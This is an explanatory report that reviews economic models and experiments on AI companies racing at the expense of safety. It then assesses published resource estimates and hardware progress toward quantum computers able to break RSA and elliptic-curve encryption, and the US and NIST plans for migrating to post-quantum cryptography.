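In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share and sticks to it, so it can't punish a rival for breaking a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, which is above 0 but below the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety knowledge, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Otherwise there is no danger.

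A company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's increases. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a company's speed compared with keeping pace with safety. If both companies race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh express as an "effective hazard".

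- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both companies earn more by racing than by pacing, so pacing can't last.
- Between the two amounts, both would earn more by pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race forever. Racing and pacing can each persist.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a company gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so constant racing can't last.

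In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. A company with a small lead expects to earn 0.3448 if it keeps racing. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race, it expects 0.3396, about 1.5% less. But it would do better to slow down if it expected the rival to pace too after catching up. Companies facing the same danger and profits can therefore end up racing or pacing, depending on what they expect each other to do.

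In this model, greater danger makes it easier for companies to hold back, because they fear losing their own profits. This is only partly reassuring because companies respond to the danger they perceive, so two companies that underestimated a high risk would behave as if it were low.

Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, it can race while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, and it will already have a lead when the rival finds out. When the danger is in the middle range, companies can sustain pacing if the delay before discovery is short, but not always if it is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access like an employee's.

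This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the information is different. In their model, teams learn who is close behind and can respond only by cutting precautions. Here, companies learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace and can respond if it hasn't. An evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to its limits, without revealing how good its models are, might therefore provide much of the benefit while avoiding some of the harm.

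### Companies that race toward a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed pool of resources that companies divide between speed and safety. As in the other models, splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely. In the model, companies keep racing once their number passes a critical level, even though they expect AGI's arrival to do them more harm than good.

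A company that drops out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by somebody else, so it may as well stay in and try to win, Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. This could be why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they keep building it. A rule that binds everyone would let them slow down without losing to a rival.

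Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when many companies are competing, but when there are few, the extra computing power can leave room for more safety work. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That could reduce risk in the model, but it would also leave a few companies with a great deal of power, which is a different danger.

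The article also reports that if one company credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful, finding that with three companies, a small act of restraint slows the rivals only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, and even drastic restraint by one company has only a modest effect. A company that hopes to lead by example would need to know how much its rivals value winning, which is hard to observe from outside.

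### What people did in an experimental race

Models assume that people calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. Pairs of participants chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. A Safe move advanced the player one step, while an Unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

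A player's chance of a setback after winning or tying also rose with their proportion of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that a separate test of their appetite for risk would predict their choices.

Neither prediction held up. Players facing a maximum of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and the risk test didn't predict who would play Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

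The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had moved safely, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

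The experiment also differs from an AI race in who bears the danger. A careless player could suffer a setback but couldn't harm the rival. Participants took many risks even though they alone would bear the consequences, which fits Gan's emphasis on the contest. But the experiment can't show what companies would do when a mistake would hurt everyone.

### Can competition reward safety?

Experts who study AI risk also tend to worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, sharing the top of the list with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

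On average, the experts who rated competitive dynamics gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance at 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions, one of the largest reductions for any of the risks. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is a much lower bar. The figures are based on opinions, not on any record of past races.

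Like Gan, Saeri and colleagues say that a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefits. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have especially weak incentives to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. They see competition between countries creating the same pressure to choose speed over safety.

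But competition can also reward caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that legal liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable systems can change the outcome. A bank won't keep paying for an AI system that corrupts its records, and it may sue the supplier. The experts in the Delphi study also judged developers to be at moderate risk from lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. One counterargument in the study is that developers want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

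It is fair to criticize the models for ignoring sales lost through carelessness. Armstrong's teams have no customers, and Gan's earn nothing from theirs until the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh include profits, but these depend on how capable an AI model is, not how reliable it is. If carelessness costs a company sales, skipping precautions gives it less of an advantage. In Armstrong's model, that is like raising *μ*. Two teams that are bitter enemies choose complete safety once *μ* reaches 2.

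Market pressure discourages some kinds of failure more than others. Customers can punish a supplier for failures that they notice quickly and can trace to that supplier. They are less likely to notice that a model has a hidden dangerous ability, or to trace an attack back to the company whose model made it possible. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if the damage would be far greater than it could ever pay.

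Reputation is also a limited safeguard because one company's accident could turn the public against AI in general. Its careful rivals would then suffer too, and the company would again bear only part of the harm it caused. Competition is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability more than it reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe.

### What carries over to quantum computing

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their model could apply to other technologies. *AI race*, an article on the effective altruism website EA Forum, gives two conditions for this. The first team must get a disproportionate share of the benefits, and teams must be able to work faster by relaxing safety precautions.

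For an intelligence service, a code-breaking quantum computer meets the first condition but mostly fails the second. Skipping error correction doesn't get a team a code-breaking machine sooner, because the machine won't work without it. Post-quantum cryptography protects the public, but the users of encryption have to install it, so a builder can't save time by leaving it out.

The hazard externality carries over to quantum computing in a more extreme form. The AI companies Gan describes have some reason to slow down because a catastrophe would ruin them too. When someone breaks encryption with a quantum computer, the victims are the people whose secrets the encryption protected, and the computer's owner may profit. Builders of quantum computers therefore have even less reason than AI companies to wait until everyone else is ready. This matters less than it would in AI because the potential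 victims can protect themselves without the builders' help.

Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which capability advances faster than safety, fits both quantum computers and advanced AI. The danger to encryption begins if a quantum computer that can break current methods arrives before users have switched to new ones. The model assumes that safety improves at a fixed speed, so developers can close the gap only by slowing down, but users of encryption can close it by switching sooner.

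Armstrong's warning about too much information applies much less to quantum computing. A government that learns a rival is close may spend more, but builders can't respond by dropping precautions, because other people are responsible for taking them.

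## How close is a quantum computer that can break encryption?

No publicly known quantum computer can break the encryption in common use, and none is near the necessary size. Helios, one of the most accurate, has 98 physical qubits, while published attacks need between about 10,000 and several million. But the gap is closing, because researchers keep finding attacks that need fewer qubits and engineers are building better machines.

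### How the attack on RSA shrank

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. The twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods, because both estimates assume the same hardware: a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond.

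The most demanding steps in the attack are Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. An error-corrected machine can do many simpler operations easily, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared "magic states", which take extra qubits and time to make. The resources an attack needs depend mainly on the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses.

In older methods, the machine's memory held a number as long as the key. Gidney adapted a 2024 idea by three other researchers and worked with remainders after division by many small primes, each 21 bits long. He then kept only the leading 33 bits of the running total. These changes helped cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,190 to 1,399. He also put idle logical qubits into denser storage, where each takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, and used a more compact way of making magic states.

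Using fewer qubits makes the attack slower. It now needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, about twice the 2019 estimate. Each run would take 12 hours, and an attacker would need about nine on average.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Within a year, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) changed those assumptions in *The Pinnacle Architecture* and estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break the same key in about a month. Their error-correcting codes protect many logical qubits together in one block, which saves physical qubits but requires connections between qubits that aren't neighbours.

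*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the estimate to 13,255 qubits. Each qubit is a single atom held in place by laser light, which can also carry any atom to any other. Atoms are slow, and the team assumes that one round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in Gidney's estimate. Multiplying their time per Toffoli gate by Gidney's 6.5 billion gates gives about 27 years. They project 97 days with 102,000 atoms working in parallel.

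*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that is both small and fast, which would use 22,593 qubits and take 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that rarely suffers bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of quantum error, so most of the error correction can deal with the other kind. But the estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, the attack would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

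### Elliptic curves need fewer operations

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers, which makes them efficient but also easier for a quantum computer to break. In March 2026, a team led by Google estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that breaking the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin would take 90 million Toffoli gates on a machine with 1,200 logical qubits. With 250 more logical qubits, it would take 70 million gates. Either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on the same kind of grid that Gidney assumes. An earlier estimate for a different type of hardware was about 9 million.

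The control electronics need about 10 microseconds to react to each Toffoli gate, and the team adds 50% for other delays. At 15 microseconds per gate, the running time is about 23 minutes for 90 million gates and 18 minutes for 70 million.

An attacker could also do the first half of the calculation before choosing a victim, because it depends only on public settings that every user shares. The remaining half would take 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to work out the payer's key and redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

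A machine that uses atoms or ions as qubits would be 100 to 1,000 times slower. It could not attack a payment in transit, but it could still attack keys that stay exposed for days or years.

Google withheld its circuits, but other researchers published a comparable design in June. An open competition to improve the attack's main step followed. By late July, as Żarski and colleagues report, the best entry had cut the combined score for qubits and gates by more than half, although qubits and gates aren't counted in quite the same way in the two designs. AI helped with some of this progress.

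### Why the smallest estimate isn't the best one

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Error rate assumed | Time per correction round | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Grid, neighbours only |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Grid, neighbours only |
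| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Ten connections per qubit |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 13,255 | About 27 years | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms, many operations at once |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05%, with almost no bit flips | 1 microsecond | Cat qubits |
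| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Grid, neighbours only |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms, many operations at once |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About an hour | 0.05%, with almost no bit flips | 1 microsecond | Cat qubits |

The design with the fewest qubits is also by far the slowest. An intelligence service might wait 97 days to break an important key, but a key that takes 27 years is safe for most purposes.

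The number of qubits a design needs also depends on how fast the hardware runs. Webster and colleagues calculate that their attack would need 9.5 million qubits to finish within a month if each correction round took a millisecond and the error rate stayed at 0.1%. The 100,000-qubit figure in their paper assumes faster hardware, so the large arrays of atoms that laboratories have already trapped do not show that the attack is nearly ready.

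Babbush and colleagues think a plain grid of half a million qubits may be easier to build than a Pinnacle machine with 100,000. Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and those connections can't all lie flat on a chip. Its error-correcting codes also lack extensive simulations and a fast way to work out corrections. Google, where Babbush works, builds grids and so has an interest in this comparison, but the three smallest estimates for breaking RSA also came from companies with a stake in the designs they describe.

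Other plans still assume large machines. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) spreads the attack over linked modules of atoms. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), a blueprint for building at scale, allows for about a million physical qubits. The low estimates are useful as warnings because each shows which engineering advance would suddenly let an attack succeed with far fewer resources.

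### What the best machines can do

Helios, built by the American company Quantinuum, uses charged barium atoms as qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to store one logical qubit in 7, then 19, then 37 of these ions, plus almost as many more for measurements. The error rate fell from 550 per million rounds of correction to 38 and then to 5, a factor of about 12 for each increase in size.

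Google's Willow chip held the previous record among other kinds of hardware, at 772 errors per million rounds, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. That rate was about half what Google reported in 2024. The exact figure for Helios is uncertain because failures were rare. The team ran the largest version 29,000 times for 20 rounds each and saw three failures, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 9 per million.

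Storing information is easier than calculating with it. When the team performed operations on two medium-sized logical qubits, the error rate was about 70 per million operations. Helios doesn't have enough ions to hold two of the largest logical qubits. The experiment also used only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate easily, and no Toffoli gates. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether errors stay this low in more complex operations.

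By a rough calculation, Helios would need nearly 10,000 times as many ions as it has to run Google's 23-minute code-breaking attack. The attack would take about 1.4 billion rounds of error correction, and 1,200 logical qubits would have to survive all of them, which gives almost 1.7 trillion opportunities for failure. To make a failure unlikely, Helios's logical qubit would have to be enlarged about eight more times, assuming that each step kept cutting errors by a factor of 12. Each logical qubit would then take nearly 800 ions, so 1,200 of them would take about 950,000. Denser codes could greatly reduce that number, but even the smallest published designs need about 100 times as many physical qubits as Helios has.

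IBM has tested longer calculations with weaker protection against errors. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, which are simpler than Toffoli gates but also need magic states. The 70 logical qubits used only 97 physical qubits in total, according to Chip.pl's *IBM przekroczył granicę, o której słyszymy od dekad* (2026), compared with about 400 for each logical qubit in Google's attack.

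The IBM experiment could use so few qubits because it mostly detected errors and threw away the affected runs. This works for short calculations. If one operation in a thousand triggered an alarm, about 37% of runs with 1,000 operations would finish without one. With 10,000 operations, only about one run in 22,000 would. An attack with 90 million Toffoli gates would almost never finish without an alarm, so a code-breaking machine has to correct errors as it runs.

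### How large is the gap?

The White House's June order on quantum innovation calls for a machine large enough for scientific discovery. The US Energy Department is running a competition worth up to $215 million, with a goal of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028. OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* compares that goal with the 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations that Oak Ridge National Laboratory credits to IBM.

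| | Logical qubits | Hard operations |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's experiments so far | 70 | 438 |
| Energy Department target, end of 2028 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Attack on RSA-2048 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion |

The attack on elliptic curves needs about 17 times as many logical qubits and about 205,000 times as many hard operations as IBM has used. Meeting the 2028 target would close much of the gap in operations, but the attack would still need 12 times as many logical qubits and 900 times as many operations as the target calls for.

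Even this comparison understates the gap between existing machines and the attack. Neither IBM nor Oak Ridge precisely defines a "hard operation", but the number is close to the 468 T gates in IBM's July announcement. One Toffoli gate takes roughly four to seven magic states of the kind that T gates use. Counted in T gates, the attack is therefore about a million times longer than IBM's calculation. It would also need far lower error rates, which the table does not show.

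A machine that meets the Energy Department's target could be useful to scientists even though it would be much too small to threaten encryption. Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications would need about 100 logical qubits.

### How companies claim to be first

Companies can claim several different firsts, but most reveal little about progress toward code-breaking. IBM says its July experiment achieved "quantum advantage", meaning it did a calculation that ordinary computers can't practically do. The machine took about 15 minutes to produce samples from a complicated pattern of probabilities. Chip.pl points out that the experiment didn't solve any industrial problem.

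Claims of quantum advantage are hard to check. If an ordinary computer can reproduce the answer, the quantum computer has no advantage, but if it can't, the output might be nothing but errors. The researchers started with circuits that ordinary computers can simulate and added T gates to make them hard to simulate, while keeping a structure that reveals errors. This let them set a statistical lower limit on the calculation's accuracy. The advantage is still measured against today's best simulation methods, and someone could find a better one.

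Counts of logical qubits can mislead too, because builders can choose how much protection each one gets. Live Science's *'This is easily the most powerful quantum computer on Earth'* reports that in November 2025 Quantinuum got 48 logical qubits out of Helios, using about two ions for each. The following September, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) described a code with ten ions per logical qubit on the same machine. In October, the record for accuracy was set with one logical qubit made of 37 ions, or 73 including those used for measurement. Helios had 98 ions throughout, so the fall from 48 logical qubits to one was a sign of stronger protection.

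Discarding bad runs complicates the comparison further. In the September experiment, discarding 0.4% of runs brought the error rate down to about 9 per million rounds, close to October's record. The experiment recorded so few failures that the true rate could have been more than five times higher.

The claim most relevant to encryption is "fault tolerance", which means keeping errors under control throughout a long calculation, including its hard operations. Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, said the October result proved that the company had the technology for universal fault tolerance (Quantinuum, 2026). The result was strong evidence for one essential part of fault tolerance, but the machine hasn't yet shown the same accuracy in a long calculation with hard operations.

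On 2 March 2026, a new organisation called the Advanced Quantum Technologies Institute announced a "Cybersecurity Apocalypse in 2026". It said that an algorithm named JVG, after its inventors, could break common encryption with fewer than 5,000 qubits. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), cryptographers quickly rejected the claim on technical grounds, but it had already spread through the media.

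### When might one arrive?

Quantinuum plans to make Apollo, a universal fault-tolerant computer, available by 2029. Extrapolating from the Helios result, it expects about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. In November, IBM (2026) announced plans to exceed 1,000 qubits in 2027. These are companies' goals for their own products, and a machine could meet Quantinuum's description of Apollo and still be far too small to break an encryption key.

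Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, expect a quantum computer to be able to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography sometime between 2027 and 2033. They get this range by varying their assumptions about error rates, error-correcting codes and the supply of magic states. The early end now looks unrealistic because the smallest published designs need roughly 10,000 physical qubits, about ten times the number IBM is aiming for in 2027.

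If someone meets the Energy Department's target on time, the number of hard operations will have doubled about every 3.7 months since July 2026. At that pace, it would reach 90 million around the start of 2032. This estimate is rough because it relies on a goal that nobody has met, and the number of logical qubits would also have to grow from 100 to 1,200 in about three years. A quantum computer that can break encryption is possible in the early 2030s if development goes very well, but delays could easily push it much later.

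Some people doubt that a quantum computer will ever break encryption. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) argues that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery because no real quantum computer exists. He says that the machines on sale do nothing useful and that engineers have never used one to factor a number larger than 15. Some companies have also given up, including NEC, which made the first superconducting qubit in 1999 and recently abandoned its eight-qubit machine.

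Recht is right that nobody has come close to breaking a real key, and Dallaire-Demers and colleagues agree that no group has yet run the full elliptic-curve attack even on a small version of the curves in common use. But Recht's measure of progress, the size of the largest number factored, is a poor one. Factoring a large number requires large-scale error correction, which builders can improve for years without setting a factoring record. For example, the fall from 772 errors per million to 5 would not affect Recht's measure.

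The first impressive factoring result may also come only shortly before a serious threat. Gidney estimates that breaking even a 1,024-bit RSA key would take 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, about half the qubits and a sixth of the gates needed for a 2,048-bit key. A machine that could break the shorter key might therefore need only a few more years of development to break the longer one.

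Researchers have therefore proposed earlier milestones. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues published elliptic-curve puzzles ranging from 6 bits, which a person can solve by hand, to the full 256. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a 512-bit version of an older encryption problem, which would take 208 logical qubits. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but solving it with Shor's algorithm would show that all the parts of an attack on RSA-2048 work together. These tests help only if the companies and labs building quantum computers publish their results.

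Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports a draft NIST timetable that would discourage the use of vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He points out that the estimates have fallen for more than a decade, and he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

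## How do you prepare for a quantum computer whose date is unknown?

Some organisations have to change their encryption long before a code-breaking quantum computer arrives, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and read it later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency says hostile actors are already doing this, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, an article about the Government Accountability Office. Outsiders can't easily check this, because copying a message leaves the original in place.

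### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three numbers:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is how many years it will take to replace the encryption.
- *z* is how many years remain until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an attacker who collects the data in the meantime will be able to read some of it while it still matters.

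Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 5 years to migrate to quantum-safe encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 9 years away. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 15 years, 6 more than the hospital has. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 15, so an attacker who copied it could read it for the last 6 of those years. A record sent today would be exposed only in its tenth year. If the quantum computer arrives a year sooner, both records are exposed for one more year.

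| Years until the machine exists | Record sent today | Record sent just before the switch in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Safe | Safe |
| 9 | Readable for 1 year | Readable for 6 years |
| 6 | Readable for 4 years | Readable for 9 years |
| 4 | Readable for 6 years | Readable for all 10 years |

In the last case, the hospital would also run vulnerable systems for a year after the quantum computer existed. An attacker could then forge credentials and break in, as well as read old messages.

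Migrating faster helps even when it is too late to protect everything. If the machine is nine years away, the attacker can use anything the hospital sent from a year ago until the migration is finished. Finishing in two years instead of five reduces the readable traffic from six years' worth to three.

Nobody knows *z*. The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026) cites the GAO as saying that experts consider a code-breaking machine unlikely within ten years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* reports that Google warned in March that one could come as soon as 2029. That looks very early given the size of today's machines.

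The evidence about *y* is better, but not encouraging. Earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use, according to NIST figures in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, the change that began with the August 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2044. An organisation that finishes in 2034 and must keep its secrets for five years is safe only if the quantum computer doesn't arrive before 2039.

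It makes sense to plan for an early *z*. Migrating too soon wastes some money, but the harm from migrating too late can't be undone, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy in someone else's archive. Organisations can also reduce what there is to steal. Europol, the EU's police agency, advises them to delete sensitive data they no longer need and to use forward secrecy, which means a fresh key for each conversation.

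Without forward secrecy, an attacker who breaks one server's RSA key can open every recorded conversation that relied on it. With forward secrecy, the attacker has to break each conversation separately. A machine that took 23 minutes per key, as in Google's estimate for elliptic curves, could open about 23,000 conversations a year. That would be enough to spy on one embassy, but it is a tiny fraction of all internet traffic, so the owner of the first machine would probably choose targets carefully. Mosca's inequality doesn't account for how attractive a target is, so it gives the same result for a bakery and a foreign ministry with the same three numbers.

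### The new standards and the hybrid method

NIST's first three post-quantum standards came from a process that lasted about ten years, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

- ML-KEM replaces the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. One computer publishes a key, the other uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the first can unwrap it.
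- ML-DSA makes and checks digital signatures, which show who issued a message or a software update and whether anyone has altered it.
- SLH-DSA also makes signatures. It relies on hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. It is slower and its signatures are larger, so it mainly serves as a fallback.

A fallback is useful because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key gives a position slightly off one of the grid points, and an attacker has to work out which one. Nobody has proved that this is hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum method for attacking lattice problems. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that it falls far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes NIST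 chose, the method would take more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical.

Many organisations hedge by using an old method and a new one together. In a hybrid key exchange, a browser sends the server two public values, one for an elliptic curve and one for ML-KEM. The server answers both, and each side works out two secrets and combines them into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to get that key. NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

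Using an older encryption method alongside ML-KEM protects users if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM before anyone has a code-breaking quantum computer. Once such a computer exists, the older method is useless, and running both costs more and creates more chances for mistakes. In November, American and Australian security agencies advised buyers to ask suppliers how they will eventually move to post-quantum methods alone (The Vanguard USA's *CISA, NSA and Australia issue post-quantum vendor questions* (2026)).

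### What an organisation has to do

Preparation starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses public-key encryption. Few organisations know everywhere they use it, because it is built into web servers, staff passes, payment terminals, software updates and equipment from many suppliers. One US department told auditors that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. OMB wants agencies to use automated tools that search code and network traffic for encryption methods and keep the inventory up to date.

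Next, the organisation sets priorities. OMB gives priority to systems whose failure would do the most damage, those that control who can log in, and those whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. Agencies must also identify systems that can't run the new methods and replace or retire them.

The reason to replace key establishment before signatures is that attackers can harvest encrypted data now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. Existing signature schemes remain safe until then, because nobody can use a signature forged in 2035 to log in to a system in 2026.

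Organisations also need cryptographic agility, which NIST defines as the capabilities needed to replace encryption methods while preserving security and ongoing operations. For example, OMB says a program should read its choice of method from a settings file, which lets an administrator change the method without waiting for a new version from the supplier. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2033, an organisation that wrote it directly into hundreds of programs will have to repeat much of the migration.

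Flexibility also creates a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weakest method that both still accept. Administrators therefore have to be able to switch off old methods as well as add new ones.

### Why signatures take longer

In October 2026 the non-profit research organisation MITRE found that suppliers were already shipping products with post-quantum key exchange, but post-quantum signatures lagged behind (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

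One reason is that post-quantum signatures are large. Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, compares a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature with 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA in *ml dsa will have to do*. A browser typically receives about five signatures when it opens a secure page, so ML-DSA signatures alone would total about 12 kilobytes. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* puts the whole exchange at around 15 kilobytes, enough to cause a noticeable delay. ML-KEM adds only a little over one kilobyte in each direction.

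Cryptographers are working on smaller signatures, but Cloudflare doesn't expect them to be ready in time. SQIsign signatures need only 148 bytes, but the scheme is slow and complicated, and it is hard to stop an attacker from learning the secret key by measuring how long the calculation takes.

Cloudflare plans to avoid the problem with Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate is the file that proves a website's identity. The issuer signs a summary of a large batch of certificates instead of signing each one separately. Each website then sends the browser a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Tom's Hardware reports that this could make a fully post-quantum connection at least as fast as an ordinary one.

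Replacing signatures also requires more people to act. A browser maker and a website can protect their connections immediately by adopting ML-KEM. But a new kind of signature gives full protection only when the people and devices that check signatures stop accepting the old kind, because a forger will use whichever kind is easier to fake.

Some devices can't make that change. According to MeriTalk, NIST notes that manufacturers sometimes make the code that checks software updates permanent. If a factory buys a controller with such code in 2027 and wants to run it for 20 years, the controller needs to support post-quantum signature checking when it is made.

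### Choosing deadlines without knowing the date

The US order of 22 June 2026 on encryption sets fixed dates instead of depending on the unknown date of a quantum computer. It is number 14412 in the Federal Register (2026), although some early accounts, including Carahsoft's *What OMB M-26-15 Means for Federal Migration* (2026), give the number as 14409.

A White House order gave each agency 30 days to name a person in charge. Agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. NIST must begin a trial migration of some of its own systems by 19 December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. The order excludes national security systems, which have separate rules.

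Federal purchasing officials also have until 19 December to propose a rule requiring the contractors it covers to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. As worded, the contractors' deadline is a year earlier than the agencies' own deadline for signatures. The rule could also help people outside government, because many contractors sell the same products to everyone.

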